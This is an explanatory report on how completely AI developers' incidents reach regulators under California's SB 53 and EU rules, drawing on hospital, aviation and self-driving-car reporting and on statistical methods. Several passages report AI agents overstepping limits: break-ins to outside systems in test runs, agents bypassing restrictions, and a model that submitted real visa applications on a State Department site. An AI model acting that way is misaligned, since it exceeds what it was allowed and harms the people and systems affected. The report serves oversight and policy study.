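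These systems rely largely on professionals to report voluntarily. California can fine large AI developers that fail to file, which might make their reporting more complete. US hospitals are a closer comparison, because some states legally require them to report serious harm.

### Harm missing from hospital reports

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked hospitals' internal reporting systems against patients' medical records. Reviewers screened the records of 780 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008, and doctors examined 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed someone. When asked whether their reporting systems had captured these events, hospitals answered for 293 and had captured 40 of those, or 14%.

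All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of all events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was an expected side effect. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Some hospitals may have lost records or declined to share them, so the true share of events reported could be somewhat above 14%.

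The same thing could happen at AI developers. If agents bypass minor restrictions every day, engineers may stop thinking of these bypasses as incidents and then overlook one that the law covers.

#### What hospitals told the government

State laws required hospitals to report some of the same events to the government. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) traced these events in enough detail to distinguish whether an event met the legal definition, whether the hospital detected it, and whether the hospital filed a report.

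| Stage | Events | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Harm found in medical records | 293 | |
| Harm that state law required hospitals to report | 35 | 12% |
| Reportable harm in the hospital's own reporting system | 4 | 11% |
| Reports to the state | 3 | 75% |

Hospitals reported 3 of the 35 events, a completeness of about 9%. They had no internal record of 31 of the 32 events they failed to report, so the inspectors concluded that hospitals had mostly failed to identify events and had rarely neglected to report ones they knew about. A larger fine for withholding reports would have done little directly to get those 31 reported. However, staff had often treated the patient for the harm, so they had seen the problem but hadn't classified it as an incident.

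The three events that hospitals reported to a state were an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer, all of which caused only temporary harm. Six of the 32 unreported events contributed to a death, so an official who read only the reports would have seen no deaths. All three reports came from Pennsylvania, which required hospitals to report harm of any severity and accounted for 21 of the 35 reportable events.

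A later study found a larger problem with filing. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined harm to patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94, and they reported five. Some hospitals had misapplied the criteria. One did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers determined that it had developed more than three days after admission. Both samples of reportable events are small, but together they suggest that neither better detection nor stronger incentives to file would be enough alone.

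Hospitals captured 14% of harm events in the first study and 35% in the second, although part of the rise may come from a change of method. The second study also counted events in hospitals' "other surveillance systems", according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Advisory Board (2025) reported that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events. Hospitals were still no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

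Clearer definitions may make reporting more complete. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization. That implies 57% completeness, far above the hospital figures, perhaps because a serious fall leaves less room for interpretation than an infection or a drug's side effect.

#### How the choice of comparison changes the result

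Any measure of under-reporting depends on the list that researchers treat as the truth. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events among the same 795 patients at three leading US hospitals. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers searched each patient's chart for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal test result, and investigated whether harm had occurred. A doctor then checked their findings. The other two were an automated check of discharge codes and the hospitals' own voluntary reports. American Medical News (2011) broke down the results by severity.

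| Severity | Chart review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm that needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary harm that prolonged the hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm that required life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for 4 of 393 events, or 1%. The 393 is the sum of the three methods' totals, so it is too high if two methods found the same event. More than half of the events were temporary harm that needed treatment, most of which would fall below a reporting threshold like California's. But reports were also scarce for the three most severe kinds of harm, where hospitals reported 2 events and the other two methods found 31.

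Classen and colleagues chose hospitals with well-established safety programs, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the missing reports. At one of the three hospitals, they also checked the methods against a fuller review of everything known about each patient. Chart review had identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered harm, discharge codes 5.8%, and voluntary reports none. A researcher who had relied on discharge codes to count harmful events would have found far fewer missing from the hospitals' reports.

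### Whether more reports mean a safer organization

If hospitals overlook most harm, a large number of reports could be a good sign, because it may mean that staff notice problems and feel free to report them. In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which collected incident reports from health services in England and Wales, told hospitals that organizations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other features of a strong safety culture.

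*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined reports from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better risk management ratings. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that staff were also reporting less obvious incidents. But reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates after adjustment for differences between patients.

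*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison after reporting became far more common. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million in a single year by 2013, as more hospitals joined the system and staff grew more willing to report. The table lists some of the correlations for 2011. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

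| Measure of the hospital | Correlation with its reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Staff say it encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say it tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff say it punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Patients' overall rating | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Mortality index | −0.01 (not significant) |

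Hospitals with a more open culture reported more incidents, but even the strongest of these correlations explains only about 7% of the variation in how hospitals ranked. The survey also found no clear link between reporting rates and how many staff had seen an incident. There should have been one if reporting rates mainly reflected the number of incidents. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

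The paper's regression results don't support another statement in its abstract, that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims. Legal claims had no significant relationship with the overall reporting rate, and hospitals with more claims per bed reported more harm.

Reporting and safety could still be related despite the lack of a link to mortality. Mortality is a crude measure of safety, and a well-run hospital may have fewer incidents but report a larger share of them, so the two effects could cancel out. The NHS studies therefore provide modest evidence that a high count indicates openness, and no good evidence that it indicates safety or danger.

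Even the link between reporting and openness may not hold for California's count. About 70% of the NHS reports described incidents that harmed nobody, and only 0.9% described severe harm or death. Reporting a harmless mistake shows openness, but reporting a critical safety incident is weaker evidence of it, because such incidents usually involve death or injury, which a company may be unable to hide. Reports are better evidence of openness when they are voluntary or the reporting threshold is low, as with OpenAI's published accounts of misaligned behavior.

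### Aviation's protection for people who report

*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* describes fear of punishment as a major deterrent to reporting by hospital staff. Aviation law tries to remove that fear while still requiring people to report.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report listed events that may pose a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt. They have 72 hours after learning of an event to report it, and their organization then has another 72 hours to notify the aviation authority. A voluntary channel accepts reports of other hazards, and reports from people who have no duty to file.

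Employers may not penalize staff for what they report. Governments also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report, although national criminal law can still apply. These protections do not cover deliberate misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Regulators call this approach "just culture".

Organizations must also analyze the events they report. If they identify a safety risk, they must generally send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results within three months. The authority therefore receives an explanation of the event as well as a report to count.

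AI laws would have to adapt this model, because the regulation mainly protects individuals and SB 53 places the duty to report on the company. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet might admit it sooner if the admission could not get them fired, so a similar rule could help AI companies detect incidents. It would have less effect on whether executives tell the government, because the company would still face lawsuits and bad publicity.

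An authority that used both mandatory and voluntary reporting would also need to count the two kinds of report separately. Otherwise, a campaign to encourage voluntary reports could look like a rise in serious incidents.

### Automated-vehicle crashes

US road safety rules are a closer precedent because they require companies to report on their own automated systems. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crashes, which covers self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

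The agency has changed the reporting threshold since then. At first, companies had one day to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Amendments that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days and no longer required reports of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because of a tow. The count could have fallen that summer even if crashes were just as frequent.

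An analyst can partly correct for this break in series by removing the tow-only crashes from the older data, because NHTSA publishes a record for each crash, with details such as injuries and air bag deployments, rather than only an annual total.

NHTSA warns that more than one report in the data may describe the same crash, for example when a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator both file, and that reports may be incomplete or unverified. It also warns that companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically can learn of crashes that other companies discover only if a customer complains, so a manufacturer with better data may appear to have more dangerous cars.

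The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. If one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million, the second has a quarter as many crashes but five times the crash rate. Counts of AI incidents likewise don't account for how much each system is used.

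### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Chart reviews require complete records, which outsiders do not have for AI systems, but capture-recapture needs only two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose AI developers file reports on 12 incidents in a year. Outside researchers and journalists independently find 15 reportable incidents from the same year, and 6 incidents appear on both lists. The filings therefore cover 6 of the outsiders' 15 incidents, or 40%. If they cover the same share of all incidents, then 12 must be 40% of the total:

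estimated total = 12 × 15 / 6 = 30

Completeness is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The two lists contain 21 different incidents, so by this estimate about nine more appear on neither list.

With numbers this small, the result depends heavily on a few matches.

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 20% |
| 5 | 36 | 33% |
| 6 | 30 | 40% |
| 7 | 26 | 47% |

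Failing to recognize a single match would raise the estimate from 30 to 36. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. A common version of the formula for small samples gives 29, with a 95% range of roughly 18 to 39, although the total cannot be lower than the 21 incidents already known.

#### When one list influences the other

The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Press coverage can easily violate this assumption, because a company may file a report only after a journalist exposes the incident.

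Suppose 45 incidents occurred. Outsiders found 15 of them, and developers reported nine without outside pressure, including three that outsiders had also found. The formula correctly gives 9 × 15 / 3 = 45. Press coverage then prompts developers to report three more of the outsiders' incidents. With 12 filings and six matches, the estimate falls to 12 × 15 / 6 = 30. The extra filings raise the true share of incidents reported from 20% to about 27% (12 of 45), but they raise the estimated share from 20% to 40% (12 of 30).

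An authority could reduce this error by comparing the date of each filing with that of the first news story and leaving out filings that the story seems to have prompted. Outsiders could not do this for OpenAI's report about the German wiki, because the European Commission would not disclose when it was filed.

Estimates can also be too low when the same incidents are easy for everyone to find. For example, both lists are more likely to include incidents on public websites and to miss incidents confined to private computers. If developers mostly report private incidents while outsiders mostly find public ones, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

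OpenAI's 27 published incidents and the more than 80 it described to investigators are not independent lists, because both counts come from the same company. Matching lists also requires details of individual filings. Cal OES could try to match lists using the reports it receives, but a reader who has only the state's annual total could not.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hospital studies can average over many institutions, so one unusual hospital among the 189 that answered HHS OIG would have changed the result very little. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so one company's decision to search its old records could change the completeness of the whole industry's reporting within weeks. An authority would learn more by estimating completeness separately for each developer. With so few companies, it could examine them all instead of drawing a sample.

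Serious AI incidents may also be much rarer than harm to hospital patients. HHS OIG found 302 events among only 780 patients because about 27% of them had been harmed. In Anthropic's first search, about one test run in 23,500 involved a break-in. At that rate, a random sample of 780 runs would contain 0.03 such runs on average, and finding 302 would take about 7 million runs. The rate could be even lower in ordinary use than in these cybersecurity tests. Random samples are therefore a poor way to check AI filings, but software can search entire archives of transcripts, as it did in Anthropic's later search.

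Researchers have also usually taken years to measure under-reporting, and AI systems change faster than that. The hospital studies published in 2012 described patients from 2008, and those published in 2025 described patients from 2018. An AI developer may replace its models and monitoring tools several times in that time, so an estimate of how complete reporting is could be obsolete by the time it is published.

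Agents can differ from one task to the next even when the underlying model stays the same. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. They also note that security researchers have documented relatively few attacks on AI systems in operation. A monitoring system that catches most known kinds of incident might therefore miss most new ones, and a completeness figure based on past incidents would not reveal the gap.

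## What confidentiality leaves visible in the published totals

Even if developers detected and reported every reportable incident, the public would see only what officials publish. California and the EU both keep individual filings confidential, and neither requires officials to publish how many they received.

### From a filing to California's annual report

In California, Cal OES receives incident reports through a portal it describes as secure and confidential. The law requires the form to ask for a few basic facts, but not for the number of people injured, the cost of the damage or how widely people used the model. Unless Cal OES asks for these details anyway, it may be unable to sort incidents by severity or calculate an incident rate.

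Few people outside Cal OES are allowed to read an incident report. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows but does not require Cal OES and the Attorney General to send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. CalMatters reported that legislators may therefore receive redacted copies. Journalists and researchers cannot get copies through a records request because the law exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act.

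The annual report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. The public should be able to read it too, because that exemption does not mention the report and California's register of agency reports has a space for a link to it. The information in the report must be anonymized and aggregated, but the law does not specifically require a total, a breakdown by type or the number of developers that filed.

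Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not specify whether an incident too sensitive to describe still counts towards a total. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a company that redacts a document SB 53 requires it to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Cal OES does not have to do this, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

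#### Incidents received and incidents reviewed

The annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so its total may differ from the number the office received. The law does not define "review" or set a deadline for completing one.

A backlog could therefore lower one year's total and raise the next year's. Suppose developers file 12 reports every year. In the first year Cal OES reviews 8, and in the second it reviews the other 4 and all 12 new ones. Its published totals would be 8 and then 16.

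Few events qualify under the present definition, so a large backlog is unlikely. But when totals are this small, one unfinished review could lower the published count from three to two. The problem would grow if California extended reporting to loss-of-control incidents without injuries and received dozens of filings a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

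The total could also be lower than the number of filings because cautious companies may report events that do not meet the definition, and Cal OES can leave those events out after reviewing the reports. Readers could distinguish these exclusions from a backlog if the office published how many reports it received, how many it reviewed and how many incidents it confirmed.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

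Large frontier developers also use the same portal to submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these summaries are not incident reports. A summary might conclude that an unreleased model could disable the company's monitoring, even if no model has ever done so.

Five developers that followed the default three-month schedule would send 20 summaries a year. A headline about "20 AI safety reports filed with California" could then be accurate in a year with no incidents. The summaries could also become much more alarming without affecting the total in the annual report, which has to cover only critical safety incidents.

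SB 53 originally required companies to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. Late amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That wording may also cover reports of incidents during internal use, which are the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover themselves.

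### Reporting under a federal rule instead

California's count would also shrink if Cal OES designated a federal reporting rule that developers could follow instead of the state's. The federal rule must be at least as strict as California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Cal OES must adopt a regulation to designate it, and each developer that wants to follow it must declare that intent to the office.

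Cal OES can designate guidance as well as laws and regulations. Guidance that is voluntary at the federal level would then bind any developer that chose it, because failing to meet its standards would violate SB 53.

The federal government has started to create possible candidates for designation by Cal OES, which can designate only those that meet the conditions in SB 53. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

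A switch to federal reporting could greatly reduce California's count. If five developers each filed two reports a year and three switched, California's filings would fall from ten to four with no change in incidents. The designation would be a public regulation, but SB 53 does not require Cal OES to disclose how many developers use it. Filings could rise again just as suddenly if developers withdrew their declarations or if Cal OES revoked the designation, which it must do if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

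Federal contracts could also keep incidents out of the count. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract for military work barred a company from telling anyone else about incidents, California might never receive reports of them.

Federal officials already learn of some incidents directly from developers. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this to the government. California would probably not have counted the episode, since the State Department processed none of the applications and there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

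### Split reporting in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, to protect trade secrets, investigations, national security and other interests. The total number of incident reports alone would reveal little about any of these, so Article 78 probably does not prevent officials from publishing it. However, Mengesha and colleagues found that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that no authority has a duty to combine or publish them.

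Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must tell officials each incident's timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute. California's form has to ask for far less. Yet the public could learn less from the EU than from California, which at least has to publish something every year.

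Which authority receives a report can depend on who built the system. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office. For example, once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, a large AI developer selling a high-risk hiring tool that runs on its own model would report an incident to the AI Office. A small German company that built an identical tool on the same model would report to a German authority. Adding up the national totals would therefore miss some incidents involving high-risk systems.

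The same event could also produce two filings. If a flaw in the underlying model caused the German company's tool to do serious harm, the company might report it to the national authority while the model's developer reported it to the AI Office. The Commission also receives the national reports, so it could match the two and publish a single EU total.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

California's Legislature made these reports confidential because, it said, their contents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A report might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. A thorough report about an AI agent may also list its permissions, its tools and the data it can reach, which would help an attacker. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.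 These are good reasons to keep detailed reports confidential, at least until the developer has fixed the problem, but weak reasons to withhold a total.

Confidentiality might also encourage companies to file. In the earlier example of a borderline incident, filing cost a company $2 million on average, half of it from lawsuits, damaged reputation and lost trade secrets. If confidentiality eliminated that half, filing would cost $1 million, slightly less than the $1.05 million for staying silent, so a company that cared only about money would file. Real confidentiality offers less protection, because Cal OES could still pass the report to the Attorney General, who could sue. But if it encourages enough companies to file, a confidential system could receive more complete reports than a public one.

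Outsiders could not confirm this, which is the main argument against secrecy. They also cannot check whether companies and officials classify events correctly. When California said that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold, lawyers and politicians could dispute this because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had published many of the facts. If a similar event stayed inside a company and Cal OES agreed that it did not count, nobody else could challenge that decision.

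GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned about recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents breached, and government evaluators, rather than through official reporting. It adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a company's report will have in California.

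Companies' voluntary disclosures only partly make up for this. Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford, which studies AI companies' transparency, found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Bommasani told CalMatters that SB 53's practical effect depends heavily on how the government implements and enforces it.

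### How a breakdown could identify a company

There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could reveal whose it was. Suppose five developers are subject to the law and Cal OES announces one critical safety incident. If the report adds that the incident involved an agent in internal use, and only three of the five use agents internally, readers can rule out the other two. If it also gives the month, and one of the remaining three had announced that it was pausing its agents that month, most readers would guess that it was the company responsible.

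Readers could also guess wrong about which company filed an anonymous report. In September 2026, OpenAI published accounts of six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Readers might try to match an anonymous entry to one of these because OpenAI had published more than its competitors. The entry could then harm OpenAI's reputation for being open while protecting a more secretive company.

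Companies can work out more than the public can, because they know their own filings. If only two companies file and the total is five, a company that filed two reports knows that its competitor filed three. If the total is zero, anyone can tell that Cal OES did not review and confirm an incident at any developer.

Statistical agencies often protect anonymity by withholding small numbers, but this could leave very little in California's report. If Cal OES withheld every category with fewer than five incidents, then in a year with four cases of deception, two of loss of control and one involving stolen weights, it would publish only the total of seven. If it withheld only one category, readers could work out the missing number by subtracting the other categories from the total.

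SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or set a minimum size for published categories, so Cal OES will have to decide how much detail is safe to publish. It could publish only a total each year and later release a breakdown covering several years. Developers could also announce how many reports they filed, which SB 53 does not prohibit. If all of them did, readers could compare the sum with the state's total.

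### What press-based databases can add

Because official filings are confidential, researchers mostly rely on databases of incidents reported in the news. Mengesha and colleagues compared the two best-known of these databases in mid-2026.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents that led to harm, and "hazards" that plausibly could |
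| How it collects entries | People submit articles and other documents, and human editors review them | A news platform groups articles by event, and language models classify the events |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Main problem for counting | One entry may cover many cases | One case may have many entries |

The AI Incident Database's 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each, so the count could change noticeably if a few busy contributors stopped. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some search for incidents.

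The OECD monitor finds articles automatically and processes news in four-day windows, so if a newspaper reports an accident in March and a lawsuit over it in June, the monitor may record two incidents. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security, but an unknown share of those entries were repeats or general stories.

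Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases by looking for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database returned only 12 matching entries for 2025, but an AI system that read them estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of the estimated instances came from two entries about broad patterns, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

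Many incidents never reach either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and accept it as relevant. If 70% of the incidents that reached each of these six steps passed it, about 12% of all incidents would end up in the database.

Sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries are the most likely to pass every step. A chatbot's shocking answer may go viral within hours. But if a credit-scoring system in a country where few people speak English penalized residents of certain neighborhoods, its victims might never find out, and journalists might never report it. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that chatbots mishandled about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Nearly all of these were private,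 so news articles could not have provided a realistic count.

These databases can show that an official total is too low, but they cannot confirm that it is complete. Suppose news reports clearly documented three incidents in 2026 in which a frontier model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, and California reported only one. At least two would be missing from the state's total, perhaps because developers had not filed, had reported under a federal rule, or had filed reports that Cal OES had not yet reviewed. If both sources listed three, that would be much weaker evidence that the total was right, because both could have missed incidents that companies never disclosed.

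## How to read rising, falling and flat counts

California's second annual report, due on 1 January 2028, will let readers compare two official totals for the first time. Both the number of filings and the share that officials have reviewed can change for several reasons, so a rise won't by itself prove that AI has become more dangerous, nor will a fall prove that the law is working, though some readers will draw those conclusions.

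### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Six causes can move a count up or down. The last column lists the observation that would best identify each one.

| Cause | Count rises because | Count falls because | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | People run more AI agents | People run fewer, or switch to models the law does not cover | Filings change in proportion to agent runs, so the rate per million runs stays level |
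| Danger of the systems | New models cause more incidents per run | New models cause fewer | The rate differs between new and old models that do similar work under the same monitoring |
| Definition | The law covers more events | The law covers fewer, or exempts some companies | The change starts when the new rule does, and disappears if analysts apply one rule to every year |
| Detection | Developers monitor more, or search old records | Developers monitor less, or delete logs sooner | The change disappears when developers run the same monitoring software on both years' logs |
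| Willingness to file | Companies worry more about being caught hiding incidents | Companies worry more about lawsuits | Auditors find that developers filed a different share of the reportable incidents they knew about |
| Backlog | Officials or developers clear old cases | Cases wait for review | Totals by date of incident stay level while totals by date of review change |

A flat count also needs an explanation, because two changes may have canceled out.

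| What may lie behind a flat count | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Nothing important changed | Use, definitions, monitoring and filing habits all stayed the same |
| More use, but safer systems | Agent runs rise while incidents per million runs fall |
| More incidents, but less detection or filing | Audits find more unreported incidents than the year before |
| More filings, but no more reviews | The number of reports received rises while the number reviewed stays level |

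Self-driving cars may be an example of growing use and falling risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of incidents reported in the news stayed roughly level from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles declined. The paper attributes the volume of incidents to the growth in driving, not to worsening safety. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

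Several causes may affect a count at once. In an invented example, developers file 10 reports in 2027 and 30 in 2028. Eight of the 2028 reports describe incidents from 2027 that developers discovered late.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 10 | 30 |
| Incidents by date of event | 18 | 22 |
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Filings tripled, but the incident rate fell by 39%. Even this comparison slightly overstates the fall, because developers have had an extra year to find incidents from 2027. An analyst could correct for that by counting only incidents that developers reported within, say, six months of the event.

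Late reports also make the most recent period look safer than it was. In the news data on self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues use past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come, a method called nowcasting. If developers have usually filed 60% of a quarter's reports by a certain date, six reports by that date suggest an eventual total of about ten. This estimate will be wrong if delays change, for instance because legislators shorten the deadline.

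Readers can also check whether severe incidents rose along with minor ones. Deaths should be harder to overlook, so a rise confined to minor incidents might suggest better detection. However, hospital records show that staff failed to report most deaths and permanent injuries too, so this check may be unreliable.

### How large a change has to be

Small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a state receives three reports one year and six the next. If the underlying rate did not change, each of the nine reports was equally likely to arrive in either year, like heads or tails in a coin toss.

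Nine tosses can produce 2⁹ = 512 sequences of heads and tails. Of these, 130 contain at least six heads (84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with nine). The chance of six or more reports in the second year is therefore 130/512, or about 0.254. An equally large fall would have been just as surprising, so analysts double this figure to get a two-sided p-value of 0.51, which means that an unchanged rate would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

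Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A rise from 2 to 10 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. The next table lists the smallest second-year count that would make the rise significant for various first-year counts.

| Reports in first year | Smallest significant count in second year | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
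| 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.04 |

The same arithmetic applies to falls. Even a drop from five reports to none could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

This coin-toss method dates from 1940 and is cautious. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) presents an alternative that detects real differences more often. In one example, a buyer of clover seed finds three weed seeds in a sample, although the seller's sample contained none. The older test gives a p-value of 0.25 and the newer one 0.09. For counts of 2 and 6, the p-values are 0.29 and 0.17. An official with counts this small should choose the test before seeing the data, because the choice could determine whether they announce a change as significant.

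#### Why a failure to find a change means little

Counts of 3 and 6 are compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from a fall of more than half to a twelvefold rise in the rate, so a p-value of 0.51 does not show that the rate stayed the same. If the true average doubled from three reports a year to six, comparing two single years would detect the change only about 9% of the time.

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. If the rate doubles, two thirds of all reports should arrive in the second period, compared with half if nothing changed. With n reports in total, the result is significant if the second period's share exceeds roughly

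0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n

After a true doubling, the share varies around 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.471/√n. To pass the test 80% of the time, the limit for significance has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below 0.667:

0.5 + 0.98/√n = 0.667 − 0.396/√n

Solving this gives √n ≈ 8.26, so n is about 68, with around 23 reports in the first period and 45 in the second. Gu, Ng and colleagues give formulas for several similar tests in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, and most of these give a total between 71 and 77. A state that received three reports a year before a doubling and six a year afterwards would need about 15 years of data, half from before the change and half from after.

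A medical example from Gu and colleagues shows how much easier it is to detect a difference when counts are larger. Researchers recorded 30 cases of heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause and 60 among women who did not, who were observed for slightly less time. The ratio is about the same as that between three and six reports, but the p-value is about 0.001.

#### Adjusting for use and for clusters

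The test can account for growth in use. If use triples between two years and the rate of reports per run stays the same, three quarters of the reports should arrive in the second year. Out of nine reports, that is 6.75, so a rise from three to six would be slightly smaller than expected. The p-value for a change in the rate per run would be about 0.80.

The test also assumes that reports are independent. If they always came in pairs with a shared cause, a rise from 2 to 10 reports would be a rise from 1 to 5 independent events, and the p-value would increase from 0.04 to 0.22.

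Checking many series creates false alarms too. Five yearly comparisons in each of four jurisdictions make 20 tests, and up to one would look significant by chance even if no rate changed.

A tiny p-value cannot rule out a problem with the data. Mengesha and colleagues examined Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. The number of breaches at large financial organizations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, a change that chance would produce less than once in a million times. Yet recorded breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They think the fall reflects noise and changes in which organizations sent data to Verizon. Most of the sector's records did not give the victim's size, so some of those victims could also have been large organizations.

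### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for cases where no official count exists. It starts with a precisely worded question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For incidents like those of 2026, an analyst might ask, "Each calendar year, how many test runs of AI agents with internet access involve a break-in to an outside system?"

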